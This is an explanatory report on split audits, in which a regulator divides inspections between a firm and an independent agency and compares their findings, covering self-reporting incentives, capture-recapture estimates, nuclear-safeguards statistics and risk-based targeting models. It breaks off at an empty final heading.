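# Checking Firms' Self-Reported Compliance with Split Audits

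## Self-reports, inspections and split audits

Much of modern regulation relies on self-reports, which are firms' own statements to a regulator about whether they meet a rule. A factory tells an environmental agency how much it emits, a bank tells its supervisor how much capital it holds, and an American employer must notify the workplace-safety agency within eight hours when someone dies on the job. The regulator checks a fraction of the reports and punishes firms whose reports it finds to be false. *Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes the same arrangement in income tax, drug safety and police interviews, where a confession works as a self-report and earns a lighter sentence.

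A split audit is one way to check a firm's self-reports. The regulator picks a set of cases, often ones that look suspicious in the data, and divides their inspection between the firm and an independent agency. It then compares their findings. If the firm's inspectors find violations at 4% of their sites and the agency's find them at 20% of similar sites, the regulator has reason to doubt the firm's other reports too.

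### Why regulators rely on firms' own reports

Firms know far more about their operations than any inspector can learn. Occidental Petroleum once estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking gases at four facilities in Texas, which produced 4 to 7 million pieces of data. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite this estimate in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) to show that even a firm can find it hard to know whether it complies. An agency with a few dozen inspectors for thousands of plants could not collect such data itself.

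Self-reports also save money. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two gains. The authority does not have to detect the people who come forward, and those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. Both gains disappear if violators keep quiet, so the regulator has to make reporting cost them less than keeping quiet.

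### When a firm reports a violation it has found

Take a firm that has discovered a violation at one of its plants. It can report the violation and pay a penalty *r*. Or it can hide the violation, in which case the regulator finds out with probability *p* and imposes a larger penalty *F*. Hiding costs *p* × *F* on average, so a firm that looks only at the expected cost reports when

*r* < *p* × *F*.

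Suppose, with invented figures, that *r* is 10,000, *F* is 100,000 and *p* is 5%. Hiding costs the firm an expected 5,000, less than the 10,000 cost of reporting, so it hides. If *p* rises to 15%, the expected cost of hiding rises to 15,000 and the firm reports. The firm switches at 10%, which is *r* divided by *F*.

The probability *p* is the chance that an inspector visits multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of real violations that an inspector finds and reports. If a regulator visits 30% of sites and its inspectors find and report half of the violations there, *p* is 15%. Visiting half as many sites with inspectors who miss nothing would give the same *p*.

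Instead of raising *p*, a regulator can lower *r*. This makes enforcement cheaper, but it cannot make up for inspections that rarely catch anyone. Kotowski and colleagues borrow a standard example in which the fine for a hidden violation is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%. Hiding a violation costs $100 on average, so a $99 penalty for firms that report is enough to get them to do so, and deterrence hardly changes. In the invented case with *p* at 5%, however, the regulator would have to cut *r* below 5,000, and then no violator would expect to pay more than 5,000 whatever it did. A policy paper from the Smart Prosperity Institute, a Canadian research body, names low audit probabilities and low penalties as the main reasons why many firms misreport their emissions.

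Firms also have to guess at *p*. Most models assume that firms know it, but Kotowski and colleagues think that they often do not, and that regulators exploit this. For example, the US tax authority publicises a batch of fraud cases shortly before the April filing deadline, and a weak agency may copy the habits of a strong one to look stronger than it is. Firms act on the *p* they believe in, and a check that visibly exposes false reports can raise it. A firm's *r* may be larger than the official penalty, since a disclosed violation can also bring lawsuits from private parties.

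### When a firm would rather not look

All of this assumes that the firm knows about its violation. Kaplow and Shavell's model makes that assumption, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out, but the assumption often fails in technical fields, where the firm has to look for violations first. Looking is risky because test results create records that a court can demand, and employees who know of a problem can leak it or testify about it.

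In Colorado, the brewer Coors conducted a costly review of its own operations and found that beer spilled during manufacture was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that the department would never have known about otherwise.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's model shows why a firm might prefer not to check for problems even when checking would benefit society as a whole. In an example with invented numbers, a firm thinks there is an even chance that its smokestack scrubber, which strips pollutants from the exhaust, is faulty. A test costs 1,000 and a repair 8,000. A faulty scrubber does 15,000 of harm to the neighbours. The penalty is again 100,000, and the regulator discovers a fault 15% of the time if the firm has tested and 5% if it has not.

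A firm that tests and finds a fault will repair it, because the repair costs 8,000 and the firm would otherwise expect to pay 15,000. Testing therefore costs the firm 1,000 plus half of 8,000, or 5,000. Not testing costs it half of 5,000, or 2,500, so the firm does not test the scrubber. If we count the neighbours' losses instead of the fines, testing is cheaper, because it still costs 5,000 while not testing costs half of 15,000, or 7,500.

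The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If the fine depends only on the harm, and the regulator sets it just high enough to make an informed firm repair, then it is too low to make an uninformed firm look for violations, because the uninformed firm is less likely to be caught. Some violations also cost more to repair than the harm they do, and finding one of these only raises the firm's chance of a fine.

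Pfaff and Sanchirico's preferred remedy is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. A regulator can seldom see how hard a firm has looked, so they also propose using proxies for effort, such as whether the firm disclosed the violation itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already introduced lower fines for firms that did investigate. Its 1995 Audit Policy waived the punitive part of the fine for firms that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and fixed it. It did not waive the part that recovers the firm's profit from the violation.

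The violations that firms disclosed under the policy were mostly minor. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) examined EPA case files from 1994 to 1999 and found that 91.5% of disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA uncovered by its standard methods. Of the 600 violations described in an EPA newsletter, 511 came from one telephone company's failure to notify local authorities about batteries at 229 sites. It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two percentages reflects firms avoiding bad news, because missing forms are easier to find than leaks and the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm.

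### First-party, second-party and third-party audits

Auditors classify audits by who does them. A first-party audit is one an organisation carries out on itself, or hires someone to carry out for its own purposes, as when an oil company tests its own valves. A first-party audit of compliance with a rule is a self-audit. This differs from a self-report, since a firm can audit itself and report nothing, or file a report without having audited anything.

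In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner inspects the firm. ANSI's *1st 2nd 3rd Party Audits Explained* gives the example of a manufacturer that checks its component supplier's quality controls. A third-party audit uses an outside body with no stake in the deal, such as a private laboratory that tests children's products against federal safety standards.

In this report, a "third-party audit" is an audit by a body that is neither the firm nor the regulator. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current international standard, also counts government agencies as third parties. American administrative practice tends to exclude them. For example, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses the term for its study of non-governmental assessors. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing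 a firm's findings with an agency's.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems from nursing homes to company accounts to draw lessons for AI. They concluded that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a first-party one if the audited firm picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and faces few consequences afterwards.

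### What a split audit is

A single set of findings can be hard to interpret, even when it comes from a public inspector. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, and its recent reports on the four largest show very large improvements. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) considers whether the auditors got better or political pressure made the PCAOB more lenient, but says any answer is speculative because the board works in private. Findings from a second inspector, on the same or similar audits, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

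A split audit supplies that second set of findings. It has three parts:

- **Selection of cases.** The regulator decides which sites, products or records to inspect. Usually it draws on a flagged pool, the cases that a rule or a statistical model has marked as suspicious. It may add a random sample, drawn by chance, to learn about everything outside the pool.
- **Division of inspections.** Some inspections go to the firm and some to an independent agency, both working to the same checklist.
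- **Comparison of findings.** The regulator sets the two groups of results side by side and looks for gaps.

Because the regulator selects the cases, the firm cannot avoid examining those assigned to it. It can still examine them poorly or misreport what it finds, and the comparison is meant to catch both.

A split audit can take two forms. Suppose the regulator has flagged 200 sites. In the divided form, the firm inspects 100 and the regulator inspects the other 100, so each site gets one visit. In the duplicate form, both inspect the same sites.

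The divided form is cheaper, but nobody revisits any of the firm's 100 sites, so a false finding at one of them stays hidden. This form can show only an overall gap between the two halves, and that gap is meaningful only if the halves were alike to begin with, which is a good reason to assign the sites by lot. The duplicate form exposes disagreement at individual sites, but it takes twice as many inspections to cover the same sites, and a firm may have repaired or broken something between visits. The next section discusses how large a gap must be to count as evidence, which depends on sample size.

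The forms also affect the firm's incentive to report differently. A duplicate inspection directly raises *p* at every site where the firm expects the agency to inspect too. In the divided form, lying about one site is no riskier than before, but the firm's record as a whole can expose it to risk. Because the regulator can't fine the firm for an individual site in the divided form, it needs some consequence for the gap itself, such as more inspections at the firm's expense.

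"Split audit" is a working term, not an established one in regulation. Machine-learning researchers use it for something unrelated. In *ContractRL* (2026), it means checking that the records used to train a model do not overlap with those used to test it. The nearest standard term is ISO's "joint audit", in which two or more auditing organisations examine one organisation together. That definition does not require the audited firm to inspect anything or anyone to compare separate findings. Few real schemes have all three parts of the design.

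### What makes an inspector independent

The comparison is of little use if the agency is accountable to the firm. ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity they audit "wherever practicable", which leaves a lot of room for exceptions. The answers to four more concrete questions largely show whether an agency is independent.

A poor choice of inspector can make findings too lenient or too harsh. Before the PCAOB existed, American audit firms reviewed one another. According to research summarised on the LSE Business Review blog, firms strategically changed their reviewer after an unfavourable outcome, and reviewers who competed directly with the firm under review were more likely to give it a bad verdict.

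In the US federal programmes covered by ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), which range from imported food to medical devices, the regulated firm generally hires and pays its own assessor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, discussed in its own section below, tested what happens when someone else hires and pays the assessor.

An honest auditor can still miss a problem if the company being audited helps choose the questions. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. Using the same tools as the audited system carries a similar risk. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for grading audits of AI agents, ranks an internal team that uses the same model family and software connections as the system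 under audit no higher than a company vouching for itself.

A firm that sees an audit's results first can control how they are made public. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit and then passed all public communication of the results through its own public-relations channels. Anyone who wanted to read them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a split audit, a firm that learns what the agency found before it submits its own findings can also adjust them to match, so both sides should submit their results to the regulator before either sees the other's.

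## What a split audit can measure

Suppose a regulator has flagged 400 of a firm's sites as suspicious. It randomly assigns 200 of them to the firm's own inspectors and the other 200 to an independent agency. The firm's inspectors report violations at 20 of their 200 sites (10%), and the agency reports violations at 60 of its 200 (30%).

### The gap and its margin of error

The gap is 20 percentage points. Two equally good and honest teams would also show some gap, because the lot might happen to give one of them more of the bad sites. The standard error measures how large such accidental gaps tend to be. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* sites, it is

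√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

With rates of 10% and 30% and 200 sites on each side, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated 20-point gap, from 12.4 to 27.6 points. Zero is far outside this interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

A regulator that compares many firms needs a stricter test. Among 100 honest firms, two or three would show an incriminating gap of more than 1.96 standard errors by chance. At three standard errors, a threshold that nuclear inspectors use, this happens to about one honest firm in 740. The invented gap is more than five standard errors.

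The formula assumes that the random draw assigned each site separately. If it instead assigned whole factories of ten sites each, and sites in the same factory tend to have the same faults, then 200 sites provide less information than 200 separately assigned sites would. Even a correlation of 0.1 between sites in the same factory would raise the standard error to 5.3 points.

### The firm's detection rate

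The regulator doesn't know how many of the 400 sites really break the rule. It can still estimate how much the firm misses compared with the agency. Call the true share of violating sites *v*, which is the same in both halves apart from chance. If the firm finds and reports a share *a* of its violations, it will report violations at *v* × *a* of its sites. If the agency finds and reports a share *b*, its rate will be *v* × *b*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

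(*v* × *a*) / (*v* × *b*) = *a* / *b*,

and the unknown *v* drops out. In the example the ratio is 10% divided by 30%, so the firm reports about one violation for every three that the agency would have reported. The 95% interval for this ratio is wide, from 21% to 53%.

The ratio measures the firm's detection rate only relative to the agency's. If the agency finds every violation, the firm's rate is 33% and the pool contains about 120 violations. If the agency finds three quarters of them, the firm's rate is 25% and the pool contains about 160. The agency's rate cannot exceed 100%, so 33% is the highest estimate of the firm's rate that these findings allow.

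This calculation understates the firm's detection rate if inspectors report violations that do not exist. Suppose the agency catches every real violation but also wrongly faults one compliant site in ten. Then its 30% corresponds to a true violation rate of 22%, and the firm's detection rate is 45% instead of 33%.

Assigning sites at random matters just as much. Suppose the pool contains 80 violations and both teams find and report every violation at their sites, but the firm picked its own 200 sites. It picked the well-run ones, which have 20 violations, and left the agency the sites with the other 60. The firm reports 10% and the agency 30%, as before, although nobody missed or hid anything. A regulator that keeps the worst sites for its own inspectors will create the same false gap.

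The regulator itself should therefore fix the list of sites and then randomly assign them to the two teams. It should also count each site under the team it was originally assigned to, because the two halves stop being alike if the firm can hand back awkward sites as inaccessible.

### Violations outside the flagged pool

The agency's 30% describes only sites that already looked suspicious. Suppose the firm has 10,000 sites and the agency also inspects a random sample of 300 from the 9,600 that nobody flagged. It finds violations at six of them, or 2%. At that rate, about 192 of the unflagged sites have violations. Adding the 120 from the pool gives an estimated 312, or 3.1% of all sites. The rate in the pool is almost ten times the overall rate, but more than 60% of the estimated violations are outside the pool.

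Six findings are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the 2% rate runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or between 90 and 410 violations outside the pool. If the regulator wants a better overall figure, it should next inspect more sites outside the pool rather than more flagged ones.

American regulators have often run targeted inspections without random ones. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007) criticised compliance rates based only on targeted inspections as biased and probably unrepresentative. States resisted random inspections because they expected to waste visits on sites without violations. The report examined five federal programmes that had met similar resistance, and all five combined random inspections with visits to known or suspected violators.

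One of the five programmes checks whether shops sell tobacco to minors. States send minors into randomly chosen shops to try to buy it. The national share of shops that broke the rule fell from 42% in 1996 to 10.9% in 2006. Visiting only suspicious shops could not have measured this decline, because the rate would also have changed whenever officials changed which shops they suspected.

Another programme, which keeps plant pests out of the country, calculates one rate of pest entry from its regular inspections and a second from extra random ones. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, its staff then look for the reasons the two rates differ. Random inspections can thus reveal risks that the regular, targeted ones missed.

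### When both teams inspect the same sites

In the duplicate form, the firm and the agency inspect the same 200 sites. Suppose the firm again finds 20 violations and the agency finds 60, with 15 found by both.

| | Agency found a violation | Agency found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm reported a violation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Firm reported none | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

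The overlap between the two teams' findings lets auditors estimate how many violations both teams missed. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Here the agency's 60 violations play the part of the second catch. The firm had reported 15 of them, or 25%. If it did equally well on the violations that the agency missed, then its 20 reports are a quarter of all the violations, and the total is

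20 × 60 / 15 = 80.

The same reasoning gives the agency a detection rate of 75%, because it found 15 of the firm's 20 violations. The two teams found 65 different violations between them, so about 15 remain among the 135 sites where neither found anything. The Chapman estimator, a common correction for small numbers, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives a total of 79, with a 95% interval of about 63 to 95, though the true total can't be below the 65 already found.

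Public-health researchers use the same calculation to check whether doctors report infections. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* divided the number of reported cases by the capture-recapture total to get the share of cases that the reporting system picked up. For the invented firm, that share is 20 divided by 80, or 25%.

The duplicate form also measures the gap more precisely, because both teams inspect the same sites and chance differences between samples no longer affect it. The standard error falls from 3.9 points to 3.2 with the same 400 inspections.

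### When capture-recapture gives the wrong total

The estimate of 80 depends on several assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four: the population stays the same, researchers can match cases between the two sources, neither source relies on the other, and every case has the same chance of appearing in each source.

Each of these can fail in a split audit. If the firm reports a missing label and the agency finds a leak at the same site, counting the two findings as one violation inflates the overlap. If the firm repairs five of the 15 shared violations before the agency arrives, the agency finds 55 and the overlap shrinks to ten, which raises the estimate to 20 × 55 / 10, or 110.

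The most likely problem is that some violations are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 120 violations, 60 obvious and 60 hidden. The firm reports a third of the obvious ones and none of the hidden ones. The agency finds three quarters of the obvious ones and a quarter of the hidden ones. The firm then has 20 findings and the agency has 60, with 15 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the estimate is still 80, which is a third too low.

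In general, the estimate is too low if a case that appears in one source is more likely to appear in the other, and too high if it is less likely to. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* identifies underestimation as a possible problem with hospital data, because the doctors who record a diagnosis for the hospital often also notify the disease registers.

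A firm can produce the same error on purpose. If it reports only violations it expects the agency to find, all 20 of its reports may be among the agency's 60. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of 60, which implies that the agency found every violation.

Two sets of findings aren't enough to tell whether this has happened. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that testing whether two sources are independent requires a third. A regulator could send a third team to some of the sites, preferably one that uses different methods.

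The regulator can also design the audit to remove some of the dependence. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes adding a random sample, called an anchor stream, to voluntary disease testing. Officials don't tell people they are in the sample until voluntary testing has closed for the day, so the sample can't influence who volunteers. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) adds that the other source can then be unrepresentative to any degree.

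In a split audit, the firm should file its findings before the sites that the agency will revisit are drawn at random, so that it can't tailor its reports to the selection. Random selection does not help with violations that both teams tend to overlook, and the basic form of the 2022 proposal also assumes that the tests make no errors.

### How nuclear inspectors compare measurements

Nuclear safeguards apply a version of the duplicate form to measured quantities. A plant operator declares how much uranium or plutonium each drum or cylinder contains, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then remeasure a sample of the items. They want to catch an operator who removes material and leaves the records unchanged. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the only way to detect this is to measure the containers and compare the results with the declaration.

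The inspectors take the average difference between the operator's and their own figures, and scale it up to the whole group of items. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, give the formula as

*D* = *N* × average of (*O* − *I*),

where *N* is the number of items in the group, *O* is the operator's figure for an item in the sample and *I* is the inspector's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant declares 400 drums of uranium. The inspectors measure 20 of them and find that the declarations are on average 0.05 kg too high. *D* is then 400 × 0.05, or 20 kg.

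Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on the quality of the measurements. Random error varies from drum to drum and averages out over many measurements. Systematic error, such as a badly calibrated scale, affects every drum alike. In the simplest model that Burr and colleagues discuss, the standard error of *D* is

*N* × √( *R*²/*n* + *S*² ),

where *n* is the number of items that the inspectors measured, *R* is the random error in a single comparison and *S* is the systematic error. If *R* is 0.1 kg and *S* is 0.02 kg, the standard error is 12 kg. Inspectors who raise the alarm at three standard errors would need a difference of 36 kg, so 20 kg would pass.

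Measuring more drums helps only up to a point, because it doesn't remove the systematic error. Even if the inspectors measured all 400, the threshold would still be almost 25 kg. Measurements with errors this large would be useless for plutonium, where inspectors want to detect 8 kg. The same limit applies to a split audit. If the agency's checklist is stricter than the firm's, 10,000 inspections will measure the effect of the checklist very precisely but won't remove it.

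Inspectors also test each item separately and investigate when a single difference exceeds a threshold. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines the use of this test together with *D*. The item test is suited to catching an operator who empties a few drums, while *D* can reveal one who takes a little from each. An older IAEA manual (1982) cites a proof that *D* is the best available statistic if the operator has falsified every item by the same amount.

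To set a threshold, the inspectors have to estimate from earlier inspections how much honest measurements usually differ. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, four earlier pairs of measurements were probably too few for a useful estimate. Thirty to fifty pairs, spread over three to five inspection periods, gave better estimates at a realistic cost. A regulator planning a split audit could get a similar baseline by sending two of its own teams to the same sites and seeing how often they disagree.

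An independent inspector can check a firm's figures even with less accurate measurements. Plant operators often analyse samples in a laboratory, while the inspectors use portable instruments that measure radiation from outside the container. According to Burr and colleagues, the operator's figure is typically more accurate. The comparison still works because the inspectors know roughly how large their own errors are.

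### How many inspections are enough

Before starting, a regulator should work out how many sites each team must inspect to have a good chance of noticing a real gap. This chance is called power, and the usual target is 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of sites on each side is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the 5% level and the 80% power.

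| Firm's rate | Agency's rate | Sites per side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,315 |

The second and last rows both describe a firm that reports half as many violations as the agency. To detect this, the regulator needs 196 inspections per side in a flagged pool, where violations are common, and almost twelve times as many among ordinary sites, where they are rare. This is a good reason to compare the two teams inside the flagged pool and to use the random sample only to estimate the overall rate.

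If an inspector finds no violations at 200 randomly chosen sites, the true violation rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of roughly 3 divided by the number of inspections, or 1.5% in this case. The rule works because if the true rate were 3/*n*, the chance of finding no violations at *n* randomly chosen sites would be about 5%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, an inspector would have to check about 300 sites and find no violations.

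The rule assumes that the inspector would have noticed any violation. If the inspector detects only 50% of violations, the limit doubles to 3%, and at the invented firm, where the detection rate is 25%, it is 6%. A clean report from an inspector who misses many violations is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than one based on the same number of visits by an inspector who misses none.

In a small pool, fewer inspections are enough. The IAEA calculates its samples as

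*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number of false ones that the inspectors want to be able to catch, and *β* is the risk of drawing none of them. If four of 400 sites have violations, a regulator that accepts a 5% risk of missing all four has to inspect 211. With 100 violations among 10,000 sites the formula gives 296, close to the 300 from the rule of three.

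The IAEA often accepts a risk much higher than 5% of missing every false item. It usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of drawing at least one, and the real chance of detection is lower if the instruments can miss a false item that is drawn. A low chance of detection can still deter false reporting if the penalty is large enough, as in the earlier comparison of *r* with *p* × *F*.

### What can cause a gap

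The hypothetical firm reported a third as many violations as the agency. Its inspectors may not have looked very hard, they may have looked and missed things, or they may have found everything and a manager then deleted two thirds of it. The figures would be the same in each case. The cause hardly matters if the regulator only wants to know how far to trust the firm's other reports, since they are unreliable regardless, but it matters a great deal if the regulator wants to prosecute someone for fraud.

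The regulator needs evidence from outside the comparison to tell these explanations apart, such as the inspectors' original notes. It could also take the firm's inspectors to sites with known faults. If they spot most of the faults there but report only a third when they work alone, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

The agency could also be the one that is wrong. *D* measures the bias of one side relative to the other, and the IAEA manual notes that inspectors can attribute that bias to the operator only if they assume their own measurements are unbiased. In the duplicate form, a regulator can test this assumption by sending a third team to the 50 sites where the firm and the agency disagreed, but the divided form has no such sites.

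Similarly, according to the manual, it is fairly straightforward to decide whether a loss of nuclear material is too large for measurement error to explain, but much harder to tell an innocent loss from a theft. The IAEA therefore treats a significant difference as a reason to investigate further, and a regulator should treat a gap the same way.

The firm may also behave differently because it knows about the comparison. Its managers might send their best people or allow more time for each visit. The split audit then measures the firm at its most careful, and its everyday reports are probably worse. Suppose the firm had reported violations at only 4% of the same flagged sites in the months before it heard about the audit, and nothing else had changed since. The agency's 30% should then be compared with that 4%, which would make the firm's relative detection rate 13% instead of 33%. Regulators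 can get such a figure from reports the firm filed before they announced the audit.

The firm's reports may be poor even if the audit finds no gap. When both teams report 10% at 200 sites each, the 95% interval for the gap is ±5.9 percentage points, so the agency's team might be finding over 50% more violations than the firm's. Both teams may also miss the same things. If each finds only one violation in five, their rates will still match.

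A firm and an agency can also report the same number of violations but find different kinds. For example, the firm might list 60 missing forms while the agency finds 60 leaks. Comparing their counts for each kind of violation would reveal this, but each comparison would involve fewer violations and so could detect only a larger gap.

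## Choosing suspicious cases from data

A regulator that wants to inspect 400 suspicious sites must first choose them. The choice matters more as inspections become rarer. *Innovations for environmental compliance* (Benami, Ho and McDonough, 2020) notes that US federal environmental inspections fell from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017. One way to choose is to rank sites with a statistical model trained on the results of earlier inspections.

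### From past inspections to a risk score

Since 2015, researchers at the University of Chicago have helped the EPA predict which facilities will break hazardous waste rules. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) describes how they built their model.

They started with 15 years of records and chose to predict severe violations. Predicting violations of any kind would hardly have distinguished between sites, because most large sites have some. According to E&E News' *Watchdog*, inspectors visited 5,499 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661 of them, or 85%.

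The researchers then described each facility by its features, facts the agency knows before it sends anyone. These included its location, industry and record under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act. There were tens of thousands of features in all.

Next, an algorithm identified which combinations of features were associated with severe violations in the past. A decision tree does this by sorting facilities with a series of yes-or-no questions. Greenstone gives three examples: whether anyone inspected the facility last year, whether it broke a rule in the last five years, and whether it shipped more than five tons of waste. If inspectors had found severe violations at 30 of 100 facilities with the same three answers, the tree would give any other facility with those answers a risk score of 0.3. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, each built from a different random part of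 the data.

To test the model, the researchers trained it on data from 2000 to 2013 and compared its predictions for 2014 with what inspectors found that year. By this measure, the model's choices detected 50% more severe violations than the EPA's usual choices.

Finally, the regulator needs a cut-off, the score above which it inspects. An agency that can afford 400 inspections can inspect the 400 highest-scoring cases.

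Some early predictions for this method were much higher. In 2018, three Stanford researchers, Hino, Benami and Brooks, scored the more than 300,000 facilities that the Clean Water Act covers. Regulators can inspect fewer than 10% of these a year. The researchers predicted that inspectors who followed the scores could find up to seven times as many violations, as Stanford News reported in *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. With more realistic limits on budgets and inspection schedules, they predicted twice as many. They calculated both figures from past data, not from new inspections.

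### Testing the scores in the field

Researchers can use past data to test a model only on sites that somebody inspected. In the hazardous-waste data, inspected sites were about 2% of the total, so the researchers could not tell whether their results applied to the rest, as *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* acknowledges. The UChicago Energy & Environment Lab, which built the model, says the EPA's staff were not convinced either.

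The two sides therefore held a contest. Over several years, the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities for inspection, according to a seminar notice from Bay Area Science. In Greenstone's preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the EPA's choices and 40% of the model's. The lab reports an improvement of 82%, which matches those two rates, while *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* gives 79%. Both figures are well above the 46% the researchers had estimated from past data.

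Greenstone calculated that if the EPA had used the model to choose its roughly 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in the 2017 financial year, it would have found 214 more severe violators, or as many as it actually found with 535 fewer inspections. This assumes that the 40% rate would hold for all 1,190 inspections. The rate would probably fall, because a larger programme has to go further down the ranking.

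The contest divided inspections between two ways of choosing sites, not between two teams of inspectors. It is good evidence that the model chose better targets, but it can't measure how many violations the inspectors missed.

The EPA has since extended the model to its whole hazardous-waste programme, and the same researchers have built one for the Clean Air Act. They estimate that it can almost double the detection of violations. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project summary from the research network's winter 2026 funding round, proposes a randomised trial that would give inspectors access to the scores in stages. The researchers also want to survey the inspectors, since the scores only help if the people who choose the sites use them.

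### When a model learns where inspectors used to look

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 metal plants and 1,000 dry cleaners. Violations exist at 20% of the metal plants and 30% of the dry cleaners, but nobody knows this. Inspectors have always concentrated on metal plants. They have visited 400 metal plants and found 80 violations, but have visited only ten dry cleaners and found one. With a true rate of 30%, ten visits turn up one violation or none about 15% of the time, so this result is not especially unlikely.

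A model trained on these records gives metal plants a score of 0.2 and dry cleaners 0.1. The regulator makes all 200 of its yearly inspections at metal plants. When it retrains the model a year later, it has 200 more results from metal plants and none from dry cleaners, so the mistake remains. This feedback problem arises because the model's scores determine where inspectors go, and their visits produce the only data that could correct the model.

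Now suppose the regulator chooses businesses at random from all 2,000 for 20 of its 200 annual inspections. About ten of those 20 go to dry cleaners each year. After five years, inspectors have visited 60 dry cleaners in total and found about 16 violations, or 27%, and the model begins to select dry cleaners for inspection.

Past records also mislead when inspectors knew something that the data leave out. If they visited remote sites only after a neighbour complained, they probably found violations on most of those visits. The model would then give every remote site a high score, including the many that nobody had complained about, and adding more records of the same kind would not correct this error.

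A model's errors can affect some communities near the sites more than others. Stanford News mentions the risk of a model steering inspectors away from facilities in low-income or minority areas. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) evaluated prototype models for the Clean Water Act and found that design choices can create or reduce such disparities.

Regulators are still moving towards inspections based on risk. Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026) reports that England's environmental regulator plans to replace routine inspections at fixed intervals with a more flexible system and to search firms' waste returns automatically for anomalies. Routine inspections, though not random, take inspectors to sites that nobody suspects, so an agency that drops them should inspect a random sample of sites instead.

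### Training on random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns purely for research, examining nearly every line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train its risk models. Its other audits aim to collect unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) notes that critics object to the random audits because they burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas of known non-compliance. The paper proposes choosing successive batches of audits that serve both research and collection.

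In 2013, Norway's tax authority identified about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions that their employers and banks had not reported. It audited a random sample of 15,000 and used the results, along with about 50 characteristics of each taxpayer, to build a model from scratch. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) studied the outcome in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*.

Because the authority had audited people with both high and low scores, the researchers could check the scores at every level. Auditors corrected about 5% of the returns that scored below 0.25 and more than 40% of those above 0.75. The scores ranked people well but were too high as probabilities. They averaged 0.38 among the audited taxpayers, but auditors corrected only about 20% of the returns. This doesn't matter if a regulator only wants a ranked list, but if it added up the scores to estimate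 the total number of violations, its estimate would be almost double the true number.

For the tax year 2014, the authority audited the 6,500 people who scored above a cut-off, which was 0.82 in two rounds and 0.92 in a third. It had set the cut-off according to how many audits it could carry out. Løyland and colleagues calculated that the cut-off was far too high, because an audit cost about 1,330 kroner and auditing people with scores as low as about 0.2 still brought in more than that.

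Much of the money came in later years. Over the four years after the random audits, people in the audited group claimed on average 6,707 kroner less in deductions than similar people outside it, which was more than the average correction. The effect was almost absent among people with the lowest scores, most of whom never learned they had been audited. The calculation includes only public revenue and the authority's costs, so a regulator that also cared about the burden on taxpayers would set a higher cut-off.

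### Finding odd reports with few inspections

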